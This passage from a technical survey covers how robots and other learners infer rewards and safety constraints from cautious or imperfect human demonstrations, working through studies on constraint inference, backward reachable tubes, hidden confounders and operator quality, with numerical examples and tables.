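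Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid such a list by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. They still needed assumptions to get round the impossibility result. Both versions of their method assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also had access to tasks with known rewards, like the dummy with a fine. The other assumed the person was close to optimal and started from a network trained to plan well.

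The researchers tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in small grids and measured how much of the available reward a good planner could earn using the inferred reward. Averaged over all demonstrators, the versions scored 89.5% and 86.4%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfection. The second version's score fell from 86.4% to 2.6% when the researchers dropped its assumption of a near-optimal starting point.

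One of these simulated demonstrators was overly cautious and took long detours round penalties that it was unlikely to incur. Learning the planner made little difference for this demonstrator, with the two versions scoring 86.7% and 88.5%, compared with 88.0% for the network that assumed a perfect demonstrator. An exact planning calculation with no allowance for excess caution scored 98.9%. However, the test is a weak guide to safety margins, because a planner could probably do well just by finding the most valuable square and staying there. A cautious demonstrator still shows where that square is, and a robot that inherited an unnecessarily long detour would lose little.

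Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased demonstrator can be easier to learn from than a rational one. In one simulation, a learner watched a driver merging into traffic and had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the learner gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged. The learner knew that this driver was short-sighted, and typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%.

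Chan and colleagues also modelled pessimists, who overestimate the probability of bad outcomes. A pessimist who gives a bad outcome ten times its proper weight treats a 1% chance of collision as about 9%. A learner given this information could infer that the operator's 1 m margin was larger than the real danger required. It might not need the exact weight, since in many of the simulations a learner given the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that treated the bias as random noise. Wrongly assuming noise could be worse than making no inference at all.

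All of these demonstrators were simulated, and in one set of tests the most informative bias was optimism. The results therefore support modeling caution correctly, but they do not show that cautious people make better teachers.

### Extra care as a sign of catastrophe

A demonstrator's caution can also show how bad they think an accident would be. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, tested this in a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. Moves sometimes go in a random direction, but the player can accept a penalty to take more care. At care level c, a move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), which is half the time at level 1 and about 98% of the time at level 6.

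A simplified calculation shows why the choice of level is informative. Suppose each level takes away 1 point and every failed move ends in a fall. Going from level 2 to level 3 reduces the chance of a fall by one-eighth, so it is worth the point only if avoiding a fall is worth more than 8 points. For level 4, the threshold is 16. A player who stops at level 3 therefore values avoiding a fall at between 8 and 16 points, and one who stops at level 10 values it at between 1,024 and 2,048. If players could only choose a direction, both might walk away from the edge, and a learner could not tell them apart.

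The experiment gave a similar result. A standard method without care levels found the cliff from 10,000 simulated runs but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Hanslope and Aitchison's method, which includes care levels, captured the penalty's severity from 100 simulated runs. It also did so from 10 runs by a human player, although the inferred rewards varied considerably. The player was one of the researchers and understood the game well. The standard method also assumed that moves never went astray, so care levels were not the only difference between the two methods.

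An engineer who removes all extra caution from demonstrations may therefore also remove the evidence of which accidents would be catastrophic. But this evidence is only as reliable as the player's judgement. In the simplified calculation, each extra level of care makes a fall look twice as bad, so a nervous player who always adds three levels makes every hazard look eight times as bad. Comparing the player's care in different places helps, because a player who is equally nervous everywhere will still take more care at the cliff than elsewhere.

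Real operators have no button to signal care, so Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using speed instead, although people also slow down for movements that need precision.

### Knowledge that the learner lacks

The methods above assume that the learner can observe whatever the demonstrator reacted to. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which it cannot. Drones filming motorway traffic from above record the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that drivers use to decide when to slow down. In a simplified version, a policy that accelerates exactly as often as human drivers do in each recorded situation gets only half their reward, because its actions don't depend on the lights.

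Suppose a driver usually passes a parked van at 50 km/h but slows to 20 km/h on hearing a child behind it, which happens on one pass in ten. The car that learns from this driver has no microphone. If it is trained with squared error to predict a single speed, it will pass every van at 47 km/h, which is slightly too slow on nine passes and much too fast on the tenth. If it can represent several possible speeds, it may slow to 20 km/h on a random tenth of passes, and will fail to slow for nine out of ten children.

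The learner may also slow down in the wrong places. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, suggest that when a driver reacts to a horn, a car without a microphone might attribute the reaction to something visible. Similarly, if most of the children were playing near a red fence, the car might learn to slow down for red fences.

The car's own recent behaviour is another misleading cue. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) explain why a policy trained only on recordings can get stuck repeating itself. In the recordings, past actions are evidence of what the demonstrator knew. Once the policy is in control, the past actions are its own, but it still uses them as if they were the demonstrator's.

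In the van example, suppose the human slows on 95% of passes with a child and 5% of passes without one. If the car slows for no reason and then treats this as the human's choice, its estimate of the probability of a child rises from 10% to 68%, and it stays slow. If it doesn't slow, the estimate falls to 0.6%, and it keeps its speed. The correct probability is 10% in both cases, because the car's own action contains no information about the child.

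Swamy and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which the demonstrator knew which of five options was correct. In some versions, the policy picked an option at random and kept repeating it, despite 2,000 rounds of feedback. Good predictions on recorded data can hide the problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) reports that driving policies given the car's past positions predicted unseen human driving better than policies without that information, but drove worse.

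### Ways to supply the missing knowledge

The most direct remedy is to record what the demonstrator reacted to, though the learner doesn't always need to sense the same things. In Kumor and colleagues' example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether the driver hears a horn. A car with cameras on all sides can match the driver without a microphone, but without side cameras it earns only half of the driver's reward.

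Another remedy is to let the learner act, then ask the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reached. This teaches the learner to recover from its own early mistakes. In Swamy and colleagues' tests with simulated running robots, the demonstrator knew the target speed and the learner did not. Giving the learner the last five time steps made behaviour cloning perform much worse, but caused no such sharp decline when the learner could query the demonstrator.

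Swamy and colleagues prove that learners that practise in the environment can eventually match the demonstrator's average performance if experience reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. A wet road may meet both conditions, since the car can detect its wheels slipping and then slow down, but a child running out from behind a van meets neither.

Some methods use only existing recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden factors that the demonstrator noticed from disturbances that nobody noticed. The child's voice belongs to the first group, and the driver's response to it is specification. An unnoticed gust of wind that disturbs both a drone's position and its recorded movement belongs to the second group and is noise. Behaviour cloning mixes the two, because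 the gust's effect on the position helps predict its effect on the movement.

The method removes the noise by predicting actions from what happened some time earlier. If a gust's influence lasts two seconds, events from more than two seconds ago cannot reflect the current gust, but they still help to predict where the drone is now. The engineer needs to know roughly how long disturbances last, and the method assumes that they add to the intended action. The longer disturbances last, the less earlier events help to predict the present, and the less accurate the result.

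This method can remove the effect of the gust, but it cannot give the learner the information in the child's voice. Shao and colleagues define the learner's best policy as the demonstrator's average action, given everything the learner has observed. If nothing in the car's history indicates that the child is there, that average is still 47 km/h.

A human driver who could not hear would probably pass every van slowly. If slowing down adds 5 seconds, this driver would take 45 seconds longer over ten passes than the original driver, who slowed only once, but would protect the child on the tenth. A learner that lacks one of the demonstrator's senses therefore has reason to keep a larger margin than the demonstrator did. How much larger depends on how serious a collision would be, which the learner cannot tell from the average action.

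Querying the demonstrator is the general remedy, but it is expensive, and engineers still have no inexpensive one. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore instructions. Each of these problems has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

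## Theory: inferring safety limits from cautious demonstrations

We cannot distinguish a demonstrator's goals from their errors by behaviour alone, so most constraint inference methods assume the reward is known and attribute any detour the reward does not explain to a safety limit. But the demonstrator's own caution could produce the same detour.

### A contest between a learner and a constraint

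Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this reasoning into a contest between a learner that tries to earn as much reward as possible and a procedure that chooses a constraint. The constraint is a rule that penalizes certain situations or actions.

1. The learner finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows.
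2. The procedure compares this with the demonstrator's behaviour and chooses the constraint under which the learner's costs exceed the demonstrator's by the most. In effect, it forbids profitable behaviour that the demonstrator avoided.
3. The learner starts again under the new constraint. The contest continues until no available constraint costs the learner more than it costs the demonstrator.

In symbols, the aim is

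$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{c}\,\big[J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\big] \le 0$$

Here π is the learner's policy and π_E is the demonstrator's. J(π, r) is the average total reward a policy collects, and J(π, c) is its average total cost under constraint c. The learner should collect as much reward as it can while incurring no more cost than the demonstrator under any constraint the engineer is willing to consider.

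Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the chosen constraints leads to a learner that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. This learner also breaks the true limit no more than the demonstrator does, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero. The reward guarantee holds because the demonstrator's own behaviour is always allowed, so the best allowed behaviour must earn at least as much. The proof does not establish that the chosen constraint is the true one, because two constraints that differ only in places the demonstrator never visits fit the recordings equally well.

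Suppose a cautious operator steers a robot arm past a colleague at distances of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 m. Closer passes earn more reward because the path is shorter, but passing closer than 0.5 m is dangerous. An engineer inferring the limit considers only constraints of the form "no closer than d" and excludes any that would forbid a recorded pass, a rule that Kim and colleagues use when they combine several tasks.

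With no constraint, the learner heads straight for the colleague. Any minimum distance d up to 0.9 m would forbid this, so suppose the procedure picks 0.3 m. The learner then passes at 0.3 m, where the operator never went, and the procedure raises d to, say, 0.6 m. The learner moves out to 0.6 m, and the procedure keeps raising d until it reaches 0.9 m. It doesn't stop at the true limit of 0.5 m because nothing in the recordings marks that limit.

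The single-task version has no such rule and lets the learner break each constraint as often as the demonstrator did. If the engineer allows a threshold at every distance, the learner may come within 1 m on a quarter of its passes, within 1.1 m on half, and so on. The most rewarding behaviour within these limits reproduces the operator's whole spread of distances, including the average of 1.1 m.

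### Why the learner forbids whatever nobody demonstrated

A simple threshold allows passes at 1.25 m or 2 m, although the operator made neither. A more flexible constraint, such as a neural network, may forbid both. Engineers commonly train learners to keep some randomness in their behaviour, so the learner occasionally reaches every possible situation. The procedure can then increase the learner's penalty by forbidding every situation the demonstrator did not visit. Kim and colleagues point out that such a constraint forbids everything the demonstrator did not do, not just unsafe behaviour, and would probably work badly on a new task.

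They show this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot can walk through the walls but is penalized for it, and the learner has to work out where the walls are. The learner inferred extra walls from a single route, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each route and averaging the ten, or taking the strictest, did not work either. Training one constraint on all ten routes together approximately recovered the maze.

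Recordings of people also lead to inferred limits that are not real. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) studied real drivers on German highways. Its method draws boxes around the recorded speeds, distances and lane positions and forbids everything outside them. It then drops the rules that a learning agent almost never breaks during training, because a rule the agent has no incentive to break is probably not a real limit.

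The surviving rules forbid driving slower than 20.67 or faster than 47.47, presumably in metres per second, which would be about 74 and 171 km/h. The lower limit rules out 60 km/h, which can be the only safe speed in heavy traffic, presumably because the recordings contained little heavy traffic. Another rule forbids leaving less than 18.83, presumably metres, to the next car in the same lane. A car covers that distance in 0.9 seconds at the lowest permitted speed and 0.4 seconds at the highest, so the rule allows the shortest time gap at the speeds where drivers need the most room. A further rule pushes the car towards the left lane, which the researchers call debatable. Even so, agents trained with these rules crashed and left the road less often than agents with a hand-tuned reward.

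Recording more varied tasks fills the gaps left where a demonstrator had no reason to go, but not those left where the demonstrator avoids going on every task. If the cautious operator keeps 0.9 m from the colleague on all ten routes, the combined recordings still show a boundary at 0.9 m.

### Demonstrators have to reach the limit

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which only the true constraint fits the demonstrations. If each policy is a point on a map, and a straight line separates the safe policies from the unsafe ones, two different points on the line are enough to draw it. Each demonstrator must therefore be held back by the limit, meaning that some other policy would earn more reward if the limit did not exist. Each must also earn as much reward as the limit allows, and none may be a mixture of the others.

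A realistic map has one dimension for every combination of situation and action, and it needs as many demonstrator policies as dimensions. A grid with 100 cells and five actions would need 500 policies. Kim and colleagues consider this too many and offer a weaker guarantee. If the engineer draws enough tasks at random, the learner will on average do about as well as the demonstrators on new tasks from the same source, in both reward and safety. This guarantee compares the learner only with the demonstrators, so it does not measure how much room they wasted.

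Cautious demonstrators fail the stronger condition by definition. Their points lie some way inside the safe region, so a line through them doesn't mark the region's boundary. The table compares two simple estimates of the true limit, which is 0.5 m. It adds a bolder operator, who passes the colleague at 0.6 and 0.7 m, and then one careless pass at 0.4 m.

| Recorded passes | Average | Closest pass |
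|---|---|---|
| Cautious operator | 1.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Cautious and bolder operators | 0.95 m | 0.6 m |
| Both, plus one careless pass | 0.87 m | 0.4 m |

The average describes the operators' habits, and more passes by the same people would only measure them more precisely. The closest pass is more informative about the limit, and a single bold operator brings it within 10 cm of the true value. However, this estimate depends entirely on one recording. The careless pass moves the average by 8 cm, but it puts the closest-pass estimate 10 cm inside the danger zone.

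If nobody was hurt, the careless pass looks like any other safe demonstration. An engineer could discard the closest pass as a precaution. This gives 0.6 m if the data include the careless pass. If they don't, it removes the bolder operator's most informative pass and gives 0.7 m.

### Reasoning from cheaper paths

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use the assumption of a good demonstrator more directly. They take the task's cost function and the robot's dynamics as known. If a demonstrator chose the lowest-cost safe path, every lower-cost path the robot could have followed must violate the unknown constraint somewhere. Their method samples many of these lower-cost paths and searches for a map of forbidden cells that blocks all of them but none of the demonstrated paths.

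The inferred unsafe paths rule out many possible maps of forbidden cells. A grid of 25 cells has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, such maps. In the researchers' example, four demonstrations cut this to 256 when the method used only the safe paths, and to three when it also used the inferred unsafe paths.

Even perfect demonstrations reveal only the edge of a danger zone. To prove a spot unsafe, the method needs a path that is better than the demonstrated one by the demonstrator's objective, and on which only that spot could be unsafe. A path to the middle of the zone crosses the edge first, so the edge alone may make it unsafe. If the robot moves at most 10 cm between recorded steps, the method can prove at most the outermost 10 cm unsafe. This is usually enough for a robot that has to cross the edge to get any further.

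*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) extended this approach to robots whose dynamics the engineer does not know. The method uses only safe demonstrations, whereas some earlier methods needed recordings of behaviour that might break the constraint, which can be dangerous to collect. It first trains a model to predict what each action does. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, varies the actions at random and uses the model to predict the outcomes, so no robot has to carry out the variations. If a variation would have earned more than the demonstrator's own actions, counting the reward still to come, the method treats it as a violation.

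The method also checks whether small changes to each demonstrated action would have increased the reward. If a change would have done so, the learned constraint must have prevented it.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method that also received possibly unsafe recordings scored 0.43. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced average violations by 35–97% compared with the earlier method. All of these demonstrations came from computer-generated policies and planners, so they did not reflect human reasons for caution.

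### Staying among safe demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) infers constraints without knowing what each demonstrator wanted. It defines a constraint as a cap on how often something bad happens. Under this definition, any mixture of safe demonstrations is also safe. For example, if two drivers each get too close to other cars on fewer than 20% of time steps, someone who tosses a coin before each trip to decide which driver to copy will also stay under 20% on average.

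The method represents each demonstration as a point and allows the learner to use any point in the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If each pass in the clearance example counts as a separate demonstration, the cautious operator's hull runs from 0.9 to 1.4 m. Adding the bolder operator's passes extends the hull down to 0.6 m, so the learner may pass at 0.8 m even though neither operator did.

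The learner cannot tell whether closer passes are safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that the safe set inferred this way is the largest one a learner can be sure of without further assumptions. The learner would have to assume that the operators were optimal to declare everything closer than 0.9 m unsafe. If the operators had no preference between short and long paths, the learner could not infer anything about the limit from the distances they kept.

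In one test, the researchers collected simulated demonstrations at a road intersection where the surrounding drivers were defensive and kept long distances. They then used the learned constraints among aggressive drivers who kept short distances. The method stayed safe, while a baseline that imitated the demonstrations perfectly did not. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and when it could not find an acceptable policy, the car waited before the intersection.

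This is weaker evidence about cautious demonstrators than it may appear, because the traffic around the car changed but the learner did not have to remove anyone's excess caution. The researchers had also defined "too close" in advance, which already solves the clearance problem, so the learner had to infer only how often the car could be too close.

### The point of no return

Even a bold demonstrator with perfect judgement does not reveal the hazard itself. A driver heading for a wall has to start braking well before reaching it, so an observer sees the driver avoid a large area in front of the wall as well as the wall itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference recovers this larger area.

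Let F be the failure set, the states in which the failure has already happened, such as the car touching the wall. The backward reachable tube, BRT(F), contains F and every state from which failure has become inevitable, whatever the driver does. Being 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s is in the tube, although the car is still undamaged. Qadri and colleagues' lemma states that a demonstrator who maximises some objective P behaves the same way whether the rule is to avoid F or to avoid the whole tube:

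$$\underset{\pi \text{ avoids } F}{\arg\max}\; P(\pi) \;=\; \underset{\pi \text{ avoids } \mathrm{BRT}(F)}{\arg\max}\; P(\pi)$$

A rule against failing and a rule against entering the tube allow exactly the same policies. A policy that never fails must stay out of the tube, because failure is inevitable once inside, and a policy that stays out cannot fail, because the tube contains F. The best policy is therefore the same under either rule, so we cannot tell from any number of safe recordings which rule the demonstrator had in mind.

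A second result shows which of the two areas the learner ends up with. In the first round of an idealised contest, the learner has no constraint and goes everywhere. The best way to tell its states from the demonstrator's is to score each state s as

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes, and the method forbids those states. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the forbidden region is exactly the tube. A cautious demonstrator does not, so the forbidden region is the tube plus everything they avoided out of caution.

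Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car, a round obstacle and about 200 demonstrations. They compared an agile car with one that could change its speed and direction only about half as much. Each car's learned constraint resembled the tube they calculated for it, and the less agile car's was larger. The agile car's tube almost matched the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile robots, which may explain why researchers assumed their methods were finding the hazard.

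### Stopping distances and transfer to another machine

A vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a needs vt + v²/2a to stop. If it cannot steer around a stationary obstacle, every shorter distance at that speed is in its tube. The table gives the stopping distance for a human driver and for two machines that might learn from that driver.

| | Human driver | Automated car | Automated truck |
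|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Braking rate | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 10 m/s | 18.3 m | 10.3 m | 14.5 m |
| Stopping distance from 20 m/s | 53.3 m | 37.3 m | 54.0 m |
| Stopping distance from 30 m/s | 105.0 m | 81.0 m | 118.5 m |

Suppose each machine starts to react at the edge of the driver's tube. At 20 m/s, the automated car stops 16 m before the obstacle, but the truck hits it because it needs 0.7 m more than the driver to stop. At 10 m/s the truck has almost 4 m to spare, and at 30 m/s it needs 13.5 m more than it has. A copied boundary can therefore be too cautious for a machine at low speed and unsafe for it at high speed, so a low-speed test would not reveal the danger.

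A safer approach is to plan with the machine's own dynamics and keep it out of the driver's tube at every moment. This prevents collisions because the tube contains the obstacle, but Qadri and colleagues show that it generally makes the machine too cautious. At 20 m/s, the automated car travels 4 m before its brakes take effect, so it would have to start reacting at 57.3 m to avoid crossing the driver's boundary. Its plan therefore allows for both the driver's reaction time and its own.

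The truck would have to start reacting 60 m from the obstacle. If it started at its own stopping distance of 54 m, it would still be moving at 12 m/s with 18 m left. The driver's boundary at that speed is 24 m, so the truck would break the learned rule even though it stopped safely. If an obstacle appeared 56 m ahead, the truck could stop in time, but no plan would satisfy the rule.

Transfer works well from a very agile demonstrator to a less agile machine, because the demonstrator's tube is close to the hazard itself and the machine's planner can add the room the machine needs. But human drivers are rarely that agile compared with the machines that learn from them.

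Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. With the driver and the automated car as demonstrators, the boundary at 20 m/s would shrink from 53.3 m to 37.3 m, which is still far from the obstacle. A single reckless demonstrator could also shrink it too much, as the careless pass did in the clearance example.

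An engineer who knows the driver's reaction time and braking rate can also subtract their effects. If the driver always starts to react 63.3 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, reaction time accounts for 20 m and braking for 33.3 m. The remaining 10 m might be needed, for example to leave space for a pedestrian in front of the obstacle, or might be excess caution. The automated car should start to react at 37.3 m plus whatever part of the 10 m is worth keeping.

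### Which results survive a suboptimal demonstrator

Some demonstrators are always safe but keep a larger margin than they need, and others are sometimes unsafe. These two shortcomings affect the guarantees differently.

| Result | Safe but too cautious | Sometimes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: the learner is at least as safe as the demonstrator | Holds | Holds, but the demonstrator is a poor standard |
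| Kim and colleagues: the learner recovers the true limit | Fails | Fails |
| Chou and colleagues: cheaper paths are unsafe | Needs a correct bound on the wasted cost | Fails |
| Lindner and colleagues: mixtures of demonstrations are safe | Holds | Fails |
| Lindner and colleagues: the safe set grows to its full size | Fails if the caution is steady | Fails |
| Qadri and colleagues: the forbidden region is the tube | Contains the tube and more | May miss part of the tube |
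| Zhang and colleagues: better-paid variations are violations | Fails | Fails |

When demonstrators are cautious, the results that guarantee safety still hold, but those that would have recovered the unused safety margin do not. A learner can therefore rely on a careful demonstrator to keep it safe, provided that its dynamics match the demonstrator's, but it cannot find out how much closer to the limits it could have gone.

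Kim and colleagues tested their method with suboptimal demonstrators by adding random noise to every action. The learner did not recover the true constraint exactly, but it earned more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe. Unlike random noise, however, steady caution does not average out, because every demonstration shares it.

Randomness in demonstrations can even help reveal the safety limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that their safe set grows to include the best safe policies if demonstrators follow the noisy rationality model and never break the constraint. Under that model, every safe policy has some chance of appearing, including those right at the limit. Suppose an erratic operator passes the colleague at any distance between 0.5 and 1.5 m with equal probability. The closest of 10 passes will be 0.59 m on average, and the closest of 100 will be 0.51 m. Even 10,000 passes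 by the steady operator, who never goes below 0.9 m, would not improve the estimate.

Chou and colleagues' method can allow for caution if the engineer knows how much it adds to a path's cost. If the cost of a demonstrator's path is at most 10% above that of the best safe path, then any path whose cost would still be below the demonstrator's after a 10% increase must be unsafe. In the clearance example, suppose the arm starts 2 m to one side of the colleague and finishes 2 m to the other. The shortest path that stays 0.9 m away is 4.41 m long, and the shortest that stays 0.5 m away is 4.13 m, so the operator's path is 7% longer than necessary.

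An engineer who knows this figure will infer the correct limit of 0.5 m. One who assumes 5% will conclude that everything closer than 0.63 m is unsafe, which is still too strict. One who assumes 10% can prove only that passes closer than 0.15 m are unsafe, and can't classify those between 0.15 m and 0.9 m. Small errors in the allowance matter because a wide detour adds little to the length of the path. A cost function that rose more steeply with distance would make the inference more reliable.

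Chou and colleagues also tested the method on human demonstrations of steering a car around an obstacle in a driving simulator. They treated paths with a cost-function value below 90% of the human path's as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability they assigned to a path being unsafe decreased as its value rose. The result was usable, but its error was the largest of all their experiments.

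Zhang and colleagues' method has no such allowance. Their proof requires the demonstrator to perform as well as the constraint allows, which they do not expect to hold exactly in practice. If the cautious operator passes at 0.9 m, a variation that passes at 0.8 m earns more reward, so the method will count it as a violation even though it is safe.

This problem may appear in one of their own tests. Two simulated robots had to stay above a position of −3, and a simpler version of the method inferred the limit from one recording of each. The estimate was −2.98 for the first robot but −2.05 for the second, which would forbid almost a third of the range between 0 and the true limit. The researchers link the error to the second robot's recording, which fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well.

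Poor demonstrations can also produce constraints that are safe mainly because they prevent the robot from doing its task. Baert and colleagues had simulated robots push a box past hazards, a task so difficult that even agents who knew the true constraints did badly. They learned constraints from those agents and applied them to the easier task of driving to a goal. Compared with constraints learned from demonstrations of the easier task, these reduced one robot's penalty for entering hazards from 27.9 to 4.5, but also reduced its reward from 13.9 to 0.5. The demonstrations differed in task as well as quality, so poor demonstrators may be only part of the explanation.

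Considering several possible constraints solves the problem only if the right one is among them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) calculate every constraint that could explain the demonstrations, assign a probability to each, and update the probabilities as the robot senses its surroundings. This is useful when the demonstrations never came near some obstacles. But a constraint counts as an explanation only if the demonstrator's path was close to the best path it allows. Applied strictly, this rule gives the true limit of 0.5 m a probability of zero after the cautious operator's first detour at 0.9 m, and later updates cannot restore it. The engineer would have to treat the operator's caution as another unknown and measure it separately.

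## Robot experiments with demonstrators of unequal skill and consistency

An engineer who studies only one cautious operator cannot tell how much of that person's safety margin is necessary. Because people's habits differ, pooling demonstrations from several of them removes some of their errors, but it preserves others and occasionally creates new ones.

### Cloning pilots in a flight simulator

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built autopilots from recordings of people flying a simulated aircraft. Three pilots each flew the same seven-stage plan, from take-off to landing, 30 times. A flight could contain up to 1,000 control actions.

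*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes how a program built the autopilots by turning each pilot's recordings into decision trees (nested if-then rules), with one tree per control for each stage of the flight. The researchers kept the pilots' data separate because people can fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude by adjusting the throttle, while another keeps tilting the nose up and down. Rules learned from both pilots could easily mix parts of the two methods.

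The recordings contained many spurious actions caused by inattention and inconsistency. To remove them, the researchers cut more and more branches off each tree until the autopilot lost control of the aircraft, then kept the smallest tree that still worked. The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly, which the researchers called the "clean-up effect". Pruning may not be the only reason, because the software also averaged successive control settings so that the stick never jumped.

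The clean-up removed things a pilot did occasionally but kept what the pilot did every time, including any allowance for slow reactions. One pilot's take-off rule was to pull the stick back until the nose angle reached 4. The researchers had estimated the pilots' reaction delay and made the autopilot act equally late, so the angle usually reached about 11, close to what the pilot achieved. Without the delay, an autopilot following the same rule would presumably have levelled off too early, because the threshold of 4 suited only a pilot with human reactions.

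Some of the apparent errors were also useful. The simulator logged an example only when the pilot changed a control, so a pilot who often drifted off course and corrected the drift supplied more examples than one who rarely drifted, and more of those examples taught the autopilot how to recover.

Bain and Sammut acknowledge that the autopilots were brittle and could fail entirely in situations outside the recordings. They attribute this to the rules not representing what the pilot was trying to achieve.

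### Scatter, shared bias and mixed strategies

The clean-up effect is limited because averaging reduces the scatter in a person's attempts without changing the clearance they aim for. If the attempts vary independently with variance σ², the average of n attempts has variance σ²/n. For an operator who carries a glass past an obstacle at 12 cm, give or take 3 cm, the average of nine recordings is typically within 1 cm of 12 cm, and the average of 100 is typically within 0.3 cm. A precise arm needs only 3 cm of clearance, and more recordings don't bring the average any closer to that.

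Adding operators helps with habits that differ between people. Suppose that k operators make n recordings each. Let B be the excess that they all share, for example because they use the same awkward joystick, and let τ be the spread of their personal habits around it. The expected squared error of the overall average is

$$B^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

The table shows three ways of collecting 100 recordings when the shared excess is 4 cm and both spreads are 3 cm.

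| Operators | Recordings each | Error from shared excess (cm²) | Error from personal habits (cm²) | Error from scatter (cm²) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 9 | 0.09 | 5.0 cm |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 4.1 cm |
| 100 | 1 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 4.0 cm |

Using ten operators removes most of the error from personal habits, but adding more would not remove the 4 cm that comes from the joystick. The engineer would have to improve the joystick or measure its effect separately.

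A robot experiment also found that some errors disappeared in training while others persisted. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) trained four policies to move a block with one robot arm and then the other. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. These flawed demonstrations had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times as much jerk (abrupt change in acceleration).

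As the share of flawed demonstrations rose from 0% to 80%, the average path in the demonstrations grew by 21.5 cm and the policy's path grew by 19.4 cm. The policy therefore reproduced about 90% of the added length, but only 45% of the added jerk. When 20% of the demonstrations were flawed, it reproduced about a tenth of the added jerk. The experiment used one task and one type of policy, and it measured the quality of motion, not safety.

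Errors that average to zero can still harm a policy, because it does not simply average the recordings it is trained on. Another Maniformer experiment altered the joint angles in recordings of a robot passing a test tube from one hand to the other and inserting it in a rack. In one set, the alterations were equal and opposite, so they cancelled out overall. The policy trained on this set succeeded in 20% of 30 trials at the precise stage of the task, compared with 63% for a policy trained on accurate recordings. Each altered recording was consistently wrong about the arm's position, and recordings with the opposite error did not correct it. When a quarter of the recordings were accurate, success rose to 67%, even though the errors in the rest did not cancel out.

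Averaging can also produce an unsafe path when every demonstrator kept a safe distance. Suppose operators pass a thin pole at 12 cm, on the left in a share p of the recordings and on the right in the others. The average position is 12(2p − 1) cm to the left of the pole. With an even split, a policy that learns the average hits the pole. With a 60:40 split, it passes at 2.4 cm, which is less than the 3 cm the arm needs. The result is unsafe for any split between 37.5% and 62.5%, and collecting more recordings makes the policy more certain to follow the unsafe path.

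### Better and worse operators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared operators directly in a benchmark called robomimic. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. The researchers also collected 300 demonstrations from six operators, whom they graded as better, okay or worse, two to a group. The table gives the success rates of two policies at placing a square nut on a rod in simulation. One policy used only the current observation, and the other also had a memory of recent ones.

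| Source of demonstrations | Number | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 79% | 84% |
| All six operators | 300 | 53% | 78% |
| Two better operators | 100 | 59% | 66% |
| Two okay operators | 100 | 27% | 45% |
| Two worse operators | 100 | 22% | 39% |
| Two better and two worse operators | 200 | 47% | 73% |

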